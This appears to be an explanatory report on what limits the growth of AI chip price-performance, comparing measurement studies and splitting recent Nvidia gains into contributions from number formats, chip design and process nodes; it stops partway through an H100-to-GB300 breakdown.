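# What limits the rate of hardware price-performance improvement: research effort or physical production

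## What makes computing cheaper, and the two candidate limits

The price-performance of computer hardware is the computing speed that a dollar buys. Engineers measure speed in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations per second, and analysts adjust the dollars for inflation to compare chips from different years. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks this inflation-adjusted figure for graphics processing units (GPUs), the main chips for training AI systems. Price-performance has grown roughly exponentially for decades, so people usually quote its doubling time, the number of years it takes to double at the current rate. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's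 P100 cost in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

Over the same decades, chip companies spent more on research, invested more in factories and sold far more chips. Any of these could have made computing cheaper. Because they all grew together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed, or what would happen if only one suddenly grew much faster.

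### One chip from design to sale

Nvidia designs the Rubin GPU, which began shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026, but other firms run the fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes this strategy as "fabless" and lists 31,000 of the company's 42,000 employees under research and development. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips and buy them from manufacturing partners. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) calls design mainly an intellectual task and fabrication mainly a physical one. Design is still slow and expensive. Developing a chip can cost more than $100 million and take over two years.

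The design then goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which made about 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024. TSMC builds the chip up in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A lithography machine draws the pattern by projecting light through a patterned plate, called the mask, and using lenses or mirrors to shrink the image onto a light-sensitive surface. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, each aligned with the others to within nanometres. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to four months.

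Nvidia's Rubin systems use TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm process nodes. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer nodes pack transistors, the tiny switches that compute, more densely. The number in a node's name once gave the width of the smallest feature on the chip, but it no longer measures anything physical, and the Stanford review calls it a marketing device. According to the same review, computing used to get cheaper because the cost of a transistor fell exponentially under Moore's law, the trend that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed in 1965. That cost began to level off around 2012.

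Memory comes from different factories. A GPU sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so Nvidia surrounds each one with stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix supply the stacks for Rubin. Once TSMC's wafers are complete, a diamond saw cuts them into separate chips, or dies. Advanced packaging then joins the GPU to its memory on a shared base. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Packaging has its own production lines and suppliers. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron assemble and test the final product.

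A finished rack holds 72 GPUs with eight memory stacks each. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reported from a company conference that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month at the start of December 2026, which means more than 72,000 GPUs and 576,000 memory stacks a month. Each GPU needs all eight stacks, so if the memory makers deliver only enough for 60,000 GPUs, Nvidia can ship only 60,000, even if TSMC makes more dies.

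### Better chips and more chips

Total computing power can grow because each chip improves or because factories make more chips. A fab might make 1,000 chips a month, each running at one petaFLOP/s (a million billion operations per second) and selling for $10,000. Its monthly output is then 1,000 petaFLOP/s for $10 million, or 100 billion FLOP/s per dollar. If designers double the chip's speed and the price stays the same, the fab produces 2,000 petaFLOP/s a month for the same $10 million, so price-performance doubles. If the owner instead builds a second, identical fab to make the original chip, output also rises to 2,000 petaFLOP/s a month, but buyers pay $20 million for it, so price-performance is unchanged.

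In the real market, spending and price-performance are both rising. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while price-performance is growing 1.49-fold. Dividing the first by the second implies that spending is growing about 1.7-fold a year, though this is rough because the first trend starts in 2024 and the second in 2023. Higher spending has therefore added more computing power recently than better price-performance has.

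That money takes time to turn into chips, even when expanding capacity doesn't depend on a discovery. In November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the substrates on which dies sit, would expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production will start in the second half of 2027, and all the added capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia is also investing billions of dollars in new packaging lines at another Taiwanese firm, SPIL, and expects that capacity by mid-2029, according to Trend's *NVIDIA expands manufacturing with Amkor, Foxconn, Kinsus, Samsung, SPIL, TSMC* (2026).

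Quality and quantity overlap in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a wafer costs $15,000 to process and holds 60 dies. If 30 of them work, each working chip costs $500. After some months of production, engineers have traced the most common faults and 45 dies work, so each costs $333. With the same design, the chip is a third cheaper and the fab gets 50% more working chips from each wafer. Economists call this learning by doing, meaning that costs fall because a firm has made more units, without a separate research programme. It is one reason why building more chips may also make each one cheaper.

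A shortage can also raise the price of computing while the technology keeps improving. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Nvidia and other AI chipmakers still could not get enough chips because TSMC's advanced nodes and CoWoS lines were nearly full. Memory was scarce too. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 sold for about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and for $16,000 by August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, so the same chip's price-performance fell by almost half at retail prices. The rent on Nvidia's older H100 has risen 35% since January 2026, and the rent on its H200 has risen 160%, according to figures from the investor Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Yet Nvidia's Rubin arrived the same year,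 and Nvidia says it produces ten times as much AI text as the previous generation from the same electricity.

Chip prices rose because buyers were bidding against each other for a supply that could not grow quickly, not because chipmaking technology had got worse. Three firms make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, and CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* estimates that a new memory fab costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to build. Memory makers also cannot easily switch existing lines to high-bandwidth memory, because each bit of it uses the capacity for about three bits of ordinary memory, as Sharma (2026) explains in *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*. By August 2026, memory for PCs and phones cost five to six times what it had a year earlier. Market prices in such a year are therefore a misleading measure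 of the state of the technology.

### The two answers

One possible limit on the pace of price-performance improvement is research. Economists measure research input as spending divided by researchers' wages, which turns a budget into something like a headcount. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. If a year of a researcher's time costs €150,000 (an invented wage), that buys about 31,000 researcher-years. If the budget and wages both doubled, the budget would buy no extra research. Research input includes laboratory work as well as thinking, design and analysis. The last three make up the cognitive research input, which AI could supply without robots or laboratories.

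On the first view, research sets the pace of progress, so more researchers would speed it up. Every improvement has to be worked out before a factory can use it, whether it is a new transistor shape, a better circuit layout or a finer lithography machine. Building another fab of an existing type increases chip output but adds no new ideas. Factories also depend on earlier research, since an EUV machine is largely the product of ASML's accumulated engineering. Past returns to research look high too. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that each doubling of research and development has brought about five doublings of FLOP/s per dollar. Some research also needs no new factory, since a firm like Nvidia can often have a new design made on existing production lines.

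On the second view, the pace depends on experiments, tools, factories and production experience, which more thinking cannot replace. A team may propose a hundred ways to build a transistor, but it learns which of them work by running wafers through a fab, which takes weeks or months. Forethought, though optimistic about returns, accepts that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world. A better EUV machine makes no chips until ASML has built it and a chipmaker has installed it. Yield improves as a fab processes more wafers, and that takes time. Someone who holds this view can accept the whole historical record but argue that research succeeded because factories and output were expanding alongside it, and that it would have achieved much less alone.

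The historical record is consistent with either research effort or physical production limiting the rate of improvement. Research effort on chips has grown about eighteenfold since the early 1970s, but so many other things grew over the same period that its correlation with price-performance doesn't show which one is the limit.

To compare the two views, suppose the thinking available to the chip industry grew tenfold overnight, while the number of test wafers, machines and fabs stayed the same. If progress sped up in proportion to thinking, the doubling time of price-performance would drop from 1.7 years to about two months. If progress depended only on physical work, it would stay at 1.7 years. Neither extreme is plausible, because ten times as many researchers would duplicate some of each other's work, while better analysis would let engineers learn more from every test wafer. The disagreement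 is over where the doubling time would fall between these figures, and the answer probably differs from one kind of improvement to another. For example, a new circuit layout needs little besides thought and a slot on an existing production line, while a new generation of lithography takes years to build.

### Why forecasters ask

The thought experiment may be close to a real situation. Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, and finally building and running fabs. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the data they need to automate it. Chip research relies on the specialised knowledge of people at many other firms, who often pass it on from master to apprentice. Automating factory work would require advanced robots. The delays also get longer in that order. Training a new AI model takes about three months, bringing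 a new chip technology into a fab and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a fab takes years. The essay's three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production, follow this division.

There could therefore be a period in which AI does a great deal of thinking about chips while people still build factories at the usual speed. If research is the main limit, price-performance would then rise faster, and AI developers would soon get much more computing power for the same money. If physical work is the main limit, testing the new ideas would have to wait for wafers and machine time, and hardware would improve at about its present rate until the factories caught up.

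Even in the first case, the number of chips would not jump. With output fixed at 72,000 GPUs a month, a design that runs twice as fast doubles the computing power added each month, but only once it enters production, and the chips already in data centres get no faster.

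## Measuring how fast computing power per dollar improves

Estimates of how fast price-performance has grown since 2015 range from about 3% to 49% a year. They differ mainly because the studies measure different chips on different workloads over different years, not because of bad data. A forecast depends heavily on which estimate it uses. At 49% a year, price-performance doubles in 1.7 years, but at 21%, another defensible figure, doubling takes more than three and a half years.

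The rates also come in different units, so comparing the studies requires converting them all to ordinary yearly growth in speed per dollar. If price-performance grows by a share g each year, its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). Economists often report the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, and a natural-log rate of 45% means growth of e^0.45 − 1, or 57%. Others report falling prices. If the price of a given speed falls 24% a year, a dollar buys 1/0.76 = 1.32 times as much speed, a rise of 32%.

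### The long record

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to Dell desktops, and compared them with a clerk working by hand. A clerk who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power. Nordhaus used addition to test mechanical calculators, formulas combining arithmetic speed and memory for early computers, and timed programs such as chess and fluid dynamics for modern PCs. Errors could accumulate across these linked tests, so Nordhaus checked the result by having a PC carry out a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct measure, the PC was 470 billion times as powerful as the clerk. The chained index gave 410 billion, only about 13% lower.

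Between 1850 and 2006, the inflation-adjusted price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all of the decline coming after a sharp break around 1945. From then on, price-performance grew about 57% a year, doubling roughly every 18 months. The rate varied so much that one decade was a poor guide to the next. It rose from 24% a year in 1975–85 to 110% in 1985–95, which cut the doubling time from about three years to eleven months.

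Grace (2017), of the research group AI Impacts, found that progress then slowed. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but the same drop now took about twelve, so growth in computing power per dollar had fallen from 78% a year to 21%. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* derives the same four-year pace for the 1980s and 1990s from an early version of Nordhaus's data. Grace used theoretical GPU speeds from Wikipedia and test scores from the benchmark site PassMark, and acknowledged that sources contradicted each other and that, over a few years, noise could hide half an order of magnitude of progress.

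Later work with better data supports the finding. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extended the record to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. Its base-10 logarithms convert to growth of 57% a year in 2000–2005, 23% in 2005–2015 and only 3% in 2015–2022. The pandemic's chip shortages may have lowered the last figure, but the slowdown began before them. Graphics processing units (GPUs) slowed less, to 21% a year after 2015.

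### Which price

Prices for Nvidia's datacentre chips are hard to establish because the company usually doesn't announce a list price and large customers negotiate their own deals. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) gathered specifications for 102 of these chips but could find launch prices for only 68.

Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid when each chip began shipping in volume, using reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. It keeps that price for the chip's whole life, except for the H100, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. A series built this way misses later discounts and price increases caused by shortages. For example, it would have recorded no change when the retail price of the RTX PRO 6000 nearly doubled.

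Many users rent computing by the hour. Nordhaus calculates an hourly cost by taking 10% of the purchase price a year for interest and another 10% for wear, then dividing the sum by 2,000 hours of use. A $1,000 machine then costs ten cents an hour before running costs. Since the same formula applies in every year, it hardly affects the growth rate. Actual rents, however, respond to competition. Coyle and Hampton adjusted Amazon's cloud prices for the speed of the underlying machines and found that they fell fastest around late 2013, when a rival entered the UK market. In 2026, scarcity pushed rents up.

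Production cost would come closest to measuring technology because it excludes the seller's profit, but companies rarely publish it. Epoch AI uses a similar figure for Google's and Amazon's own chips, the amount the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes those chips look like better value than they should in comparisons with Nvidia's.

An analyst also has to decide how much of the machine to price. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 cost $218 and a Dell PC containing it cost $809. The other $591 paid for disk drives, ports, software and a case, which probably didn't get cheaper as fast as the processor. Partly for that reason, official US statistics for computers and peripherals imply slower growth, about 21% a year from 1969 to 2004, than the 66% Nordhaus finds for computing power over almost the same period. Epoch AI prices only the chip module or card, and Our World in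 Data counts only the purchase price, excluding electricity, cooling and buildings.

### Which speed

Most GPU studies use peak speed, the figure on the specification sheet. This is how fast the chip would be if every arithmetic unit were busy and it ran at its highest clock rate, which it can sustain only briefly before it overheats. Peak speed is very useful because it is available for nearly every chip since 2007.

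Peak arithmetic speed per dollar can overstate progress, because a chip has to fetch data before it can compute on it. In the Nvidia chips that Del Sozzo and colleagues studied, peak 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, while memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can fetch data) per dollar grew only 8%. At those rates, the amount of work a dollar buys doubles in two years if arithmetic is the constraint, and in nine if fetching data is. Most real workloads fall somewhere between.

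Peak speed can also understate progress, since better software gets more work out of the same chip. According to a November 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of peak computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Several groups now directly measure the speed systems achieve in practice. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. In similar tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, long conversations strain a chip's memory, so the result depends partly on how efficiently software moves stored data elsewhere. Buyers need this information, but the tests are a less direct measure of chips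 because software and system design also affect the scores. They are also too new to show a long-term trend.

Realistic tests also give different rates of improvement. Nordhaus compared two suites of office programs on the same 30 PCs over eleven months in 1998–99. Performance per dollar grew 46% a year on one suite and 27% on the other. For Coyle and Hampton's CPUs after 2015, performance per dollar rose about 12% a year for running many whole-number tasks at once and fell about 13% a year for finishing a single task in decimal arithmetic. Newer CPUs have more cores, which help only when there are many tasks to divide among them.

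*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold a year. This decline also reflects better algorithms and competition between AI companies, so it can't be used to measure hardware improvement.

### Which number format

Chips can do arithmetic on numbers 64, 32, 16, 8 or even 4 bits long. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and halving the length usually doubles the speed. An analyst who always uses the fastest format will therefore find very rapid progress. For example, Nvidia's "Huang's law", named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compares 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a 2016 chip with 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on a 2024 chip, a thousandfold gain. The 2024 figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the speed when at least half the numbers are zero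 in a set pattern. Without the shortcut, and with each speed multiplied by the length of its numbers, the gain is about 130-fold.

Our World in Data avoids the problem by fixing the format at 32 bits. Its series is consistent but misses much of what AI developers have gained, because they now train models mostly on shorter numbers. Epoch AI's current series uses the multiplication just described, so a chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones scores the same at either length. Del Sozzo and colleagues keep separate trends, with computing power per dollar growing 41% a year at 16 bits, 31% at 32 bits, and 50% at 16 bits with sparsity. A forecaster should be wary of the higher figures, since numbers can't keep getting shorter.

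### Which chips, and which dollars

A study can track performance per dollar for the best chip, the average chip model or the average dollar spent. According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100 in the last quarter of 2025. The average dollar spent on AI chips that quarter bought only 2.3 times as much performance as it would have on H100s, because most of the money went to Nvidia.

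The best chip's score and the average dollar's score can differ as much in growth rate as in level. The TPU v6e was already the best chip on the list in the third quarter of 2024, and its score barely changed over the next five quarters. The average dollar's score more than doubled over the same period, as buyers moved from the H100 to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Trade rules also affect the average. In the first quarter of 2025, about 11% of spending went on the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. The average score that quarter was 1.60, and without the H20 it would have been 1.75.

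Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into a single index, but they lacked sales data to weight the two and had to assume how fast GPU use had grown. Their estimate depends heavily on that assumption. Price-performance grew 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs reached 5% of the total by 2022, and 21% a year if they reached 50%.

Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI's series grows 49% a year when adjusted with the consumer price index and 45% in unadjusted dollars. The adjustment raises growth because a chip whose price stays the same while other prices rise has become relatively cheaper. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for inflation, so their 41% should be compared with the 45%. Nordhaus mostly adjusts with a price index for the whole economy, but he also measures the price of computing relative to wages, which suits a firm choosing between people and computers. Over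 a century and a half, computing became 7 trillion times cheaper relative to other goods and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to an hour of work.

### GPUs since 2006

Epoch AI's earlier study covered 470 GPUs from AMD, Intel and Nvidia, released between 2006 and 2021. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of peak 32-bit speed per dollar and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), which is growth of 33% a year. The doubling time was 2.07 years for 26 models that researchers had used in well-known machine-learning papers, and 2.95 years for the "top" GPUs, those with the best speed per dollar in each month.

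The machine-learning figure is weak evidence that AI hardware improves faster. Its interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the overall figure. Epoch AI also suspected that AI laboratories had moved to better GPUs over time, in which case part of the trend reflects what they bought rather than improvements in the chips. Epoch AI settled on an estimate of about 2.5 years.

Fitting a single trend line can also miss a change in the growth rate. Coyle and Hampton analysed the same 470 GPUs but allowed the rate to change in 2015, and found growth of 39% a year before then and 21% after. That slowdown is in 32-bit speed, though, and from 2017 Nvidia was adding special circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the kind AI training needs. Whether AI hardware slowed down after 2015 therefore depends on which number format is measured.

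Del Sozzo and colleagues count those circuits. Their trends for Nvidia's datacentre GPUs run from 2007 to 2025, and the 41% and 31% a year correspond to doubling times of 2.0 and 2.5 years. Peak 16-bit speed per chip grew faster, at 62% a year, but launch prices rose 15% a year, which offset part of the gain. The fastest chip of each year did slightly worse per dollar than the range as a whole, because its price rose 23% a year. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so the study's 16-bit trend uses their 32-bit speed for those years. The 41% therefore includes a one-off gain from the switch to 16-bit.

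Epoch AI's current series estimates that computing power per dollar improved 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The series covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, and weights each by what customers spent on it, so it reflects what buyers actually bought. An older Epoch AI figure, from the launch of its hardware database, was 30% a year for leading AI chips.

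Most of the apparent acceleration from about 30% to 49% a year probably comes from changing the measure. The older figures do not weight chips by spending, and the 470-GPU study uses 32-bit speed. At 32 bits, Del Sozzo and colleagues find 31% a year with data up to 2025, and their 16-bit trend over 18 years is close to Epoch AI's unadjusted 45%.

### How one table gives both 40% and 49%

For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all the chips sold by the total spent on them. Its published table has the figures needed to repeat this calculation for the first and last quarters. Performance per dollar is relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, and spending is in billions of 2025 dollars.

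| Quarter | Chip | Spending | Performance per dollar | Performance bought (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | A100 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 2023 Q1 | H100/H200 | 1.83 | 0.80 | 1.46 |
| 2023 Q1 | Other | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
| **2023 Q1** | **All** | **3.78** | **0.92** | **3.47** |
| 2025 Q4 | H100/H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 2025 Q4 | GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.30 |
| 2025 Q4 | GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.63 |
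| 2025 Q4 | Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.87 |
| 2025 Q4 | TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.58 |
| 2025 Q4 | Other | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.78 |
| **2025 Q4** | **All** | **60.12** | **2.32** | **139.77** |

Performance per dollar rose from 0.92 to 2.32, a factor of about 2.5. The two quarters are 2.75 years apart, so growth between the endpoints was 40% a year (2.54^(1/2.75) = 1.40).

The 49% comes from a straight line fitted to the logarithms of all twelve quarterly figures. The line rises threefold, from 0.71 to 2.14. The actual figure was 29% above the line in the first quarter, about 20% below it in the third quarter of 2024, and 9% above it in the last quarter. Any series that stays flat and then climbs steeply will be above the line at both ends and below it in between. This one grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Measuring from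 the first figure to the last gives a smaller rise because the first figure is unusually high relative to the line.

The average was high in that first quarter because of the mix of chips people were buying. The "Other" group, which includes most of Google's chips, fell from 31% of spending at the start of 2023 to 13% by the end of the year, as orders for the H100 rose sharply. The average dropped to 0.87 in the second quarter, although no chip had got worse. Starting the endpoint calculation in the second quarter gives 48% a year instead of 40%, so the first quarter accounts for nearly all of the gap.

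The fitted rate is the better summary because it depends less on any one quarter. But the data cover essentially one changeover, from the H100's generation to Blackwell, and the 36–66% interval comes from resampling those same twelve quarters, so it can't be used to predict how large the next changeover will be. As a rough check over a longer period, the GB300's 37-fold advantage over the P100, which Nvidia launched about nine years earlier, also works out at about 49% a year.

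### Choosing a measure

Measuring how fast the technology improves requires a fixed kind of chip, a fixed number format and as little influence as possible from what people buy. The trends for Nvidia's datacentre GPUs come closest to meeting these conditions, although launch prices still include Nvidia's profit. Buyers' costs depend on the prices they paid and the chips they chose, and Epoch AI's spending-weighted series is the best available measure of these costs up to the end of 2025. After that, current rental and purchase prices are a better guide, because the series does not cover the shortages of 2026.

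| Measure | Period | Growth in speed per dollar, per year | Doubling time (years) | Better suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus: all computers, inflation-adjusted | 1945–2006 | 57% | 1.5 | Technology, over the long run |
| Grace: GPU and benchmark data | Years up to 2017 | 21% | 3.6 | Technology, as a rough check |
| Coyle and Hampton: CPUs, inflation-adjusted | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 | Technology of general-purpose chips |
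| Coyle and Hampton: GPUs, 32-bit, inflation-adjusted | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 | Technology, without most AI-specific gains |
| Epoch AI: 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 | Technology |
| Epoch AI: machine-learning GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 40% | 2.1 | Buyers' costs, since it partly reflects their choices |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 32-bit, unadjusted | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 | Technology |
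| Del Sozzo and colleagues: the same, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 | Technology for AI |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: the same, memory bandwidth | 2007–2025 | 8% | 9.2 | Technology, where fetching data is the constraint |
| Epoch AI: average dollar spent on AI chips, inflation-adjusted | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 | Buyers' costs |

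## Splitting the improvement by technical source

A dollar buys more computing when each transistor does more work, when more transistors fit on the same area of silicon, or when silicon gets cheaper. Multiplying these three quantities gives price-performance:

FLOP/s per dollar = (FLOP/s per transistor) × (transistors per mm²) × (mm² per dollar)

The transistors and square millimetres cancel, so the equation holds for any chip. Because the quantities multiply, the logarithms of their growth factors add. Suppose operations per transistor grow 10% a year and density grows 25%, while the price of silicon stays the same. Price-performance then grows by a factor of 1.10 × 1.25 = 1.375 a year. In natural logarithms that is 0.095 + 0.223 = 0.318, so operations per transistor account for 30% of the growth and density for 70%.

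Each term depends mostly on a different kind of work. Chip designers raise operations per transistor, usually on an existing production line. Transistor density rises with new process nodes and the tools needed to make them. Silicon area per dollar depends on wafer prices, yield and the seller's profit. The amount of silicon in each GPU isn't in the equation, because adding silicon raises both the chip's speed and its price. The terms also affect each other, since the densest transistors come on the most expensive wafers.

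### Nvidia's thousandfold decade

*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the best-known breakdown. It compares the K20X of 2012, which could perform 3.94 trillion operations a second when running AI models, with the H100, which can perform 4,000 trillion. Dally attributes a factor of about 16 to number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to new process nodes and 2 to sparsity, which multiply to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, formats and instructions account for 77% of the gain and process nodes for 13%.

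The K20X figure is for 32-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit ones, which need much smaller circuits. In the 45 nm process that Dally uses for comparison, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 7,700 square micrometres and an 8-bit integer multiplier takes up 282. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number's length, so numbers a quarter as long need about a sixteenth of the area, which is probably where the factor of 16 comes from. Within a finished chip, however, halving the length only doubles the speed, so the move from 32 bits to 8 accounts for a factor of four. The other factor of four would then count as design, since engineers had to turn the saved area into more arithmetic units.

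Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction a chip handles. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead takes 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia's tensor cores multiply small matrices in one instruction, which uses about 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 for overhead. Their introduction in 2017 helped raise the speed of Nvidia's top chip from 21 trillion operations a second to 125 trillion in one generation.

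Dally's factor of 2.5 for process nodes probably understates their contribution. It covers the move from 28 nm to 5 nm, yet *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of chip technology, estimates that a given circuit shrank 5.3-fold between 16 nm and 5 nm alone. The circuit's power use fell threefold, which is closer to Dally's figure. Power may be the more relevant comparison because heat limits how many transistors can run at once. But the tensor cores also needed transistors that newer nodes supplied, so some of the 12.5-fold gain from instructions came from manufacturing.

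### How much design adds in other fields

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, measured this split for several kinds of chip. They used datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to build a model that predicts a chip's speed from its node, size, clock speed and power limit. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the predicted gain to get the chip specialisation return, the part due to design, software and algorithms.

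Better transistors accounted for most of the improvement in most of the chips studied. Between 2012 and 2016, chips built only to mine Bitcoin became 510 times as fast per unit of area. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, leaving a factor of 1.7 for everything else, which is the specialisation return. GPUs drew video games 13 to 16 times as fast by the end of the period studied, but their specialisation return was only 1.0 to 1.6. The best video-decoding chips were up to 64 times as fast as the slowest one, but their specialisation return had fallen.

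Neural networks were an exception. Researchers made AlexNet, an image-recognition network, run about 24 times as fast on reprogrammable chips, and the specialisation return rose as much as sixfold. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the return to level off as the field matured.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff's results differ from Dally's partly because they credit a new node with all the transistors it adds, whereas Dally credits it with a factor of 2.5. Still, their Bitcoin data suggest how a design change can bring a large, real gain that happens only once. Moving from CPUs to dedicated chips made mining about 1,000 times as fast per unit of chip area, and several more years of specialisation roughly doubled that speed. Tensor cores may have been a similar one-time gain for AI.

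### What a new node buys now

*Defying Moore* gives these estimates for recent nodes, relative to 12 nm:

| | 16 nm | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer price | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Area of the same circuit | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Cost per transistor | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Nvidia's P100 used a 16 nm process in 2016, and its Rubin generation uses a 3 nm process in 2026. Transistor density rose 8.3-fold over that decade, or 24% a year. Wafers became 2.6 times as expensive, so the silicon area a dollar buys fell about 9% a year. According to the table's last row, the number of transistors a dollar buys grew 9% a year, with almost no change between 5 nm and 3 nm.

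The rows are slightly inconsistent, because multiplying the wafer price by the area gives a transistor cost of 0.37 at 3 nm, not the listed 0.50. Even at 0.37, transistors per dollar would have grown only about 12% a year.

Other estimates are more pessimistic, such as the 2012 levelling-off in Stanford University's review. Or-Bach, who runs the chip company MonolithIC 3D, reports that Google's Milind Shah told a 2023 conference course that the cost per transistor had been flat since 28 nm. These accounts conflict with the table about the years before 5 nm. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) models large AI dies and includes the cost of those that fail. In its model, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at TSMC's 5 nm node and will cost about $11 at A16, the node after 2 nm, though Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than about the exact figure. The cost is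 rising partly because the newest transistors need different equipment, so fabs can reuse less of what they have. Building capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28–30 billion at the newest nodes.

Designers can recover some of this cost. The H100's die has 18,432 basic arithmetic cores, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 switched on. The spare cores let Nvidia sell many dies that it would otherwise have to scrap because of defects.

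A denser chip also speeds up real programs by less than its rated speed increases. *Defying Moore* models this by dividing an AI program's running time into arithmetic, fetching data from memory, and other delays. Suppose these take 64%, 26% and 10% of the time on a 12 nm chip. At 3 nm, 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit and each runs 2.2 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. Memory fetches take as long as before, and other delays shrink by a factor of 2.6 under a middling assumption. The program now takes 0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6 = 0.34 of its former time, a speedup of 2.9. In the article's test on two earlier Nvidia chips, the model predicted a 2.3-fold speedup for the language model BERT, compared with a measured speedup of 2.1.

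The assumption about memory makes this an estimate of what the node alone contributes. In practice memory makers also improve their chips, and an AI developer buys both improvements together.

### From the H100 to the GB300

NVIDIA's specifications make it possible to split a more recent gain by technical source. Without sparsity, the H100 (2022) reaches 2 petaFLOP/s in its fastest format, which is 8-bit. Blackwell Ultra (2025), the GPU in the GB300, reaches 15 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, also without sparsity, which is 7.5 times as fast.

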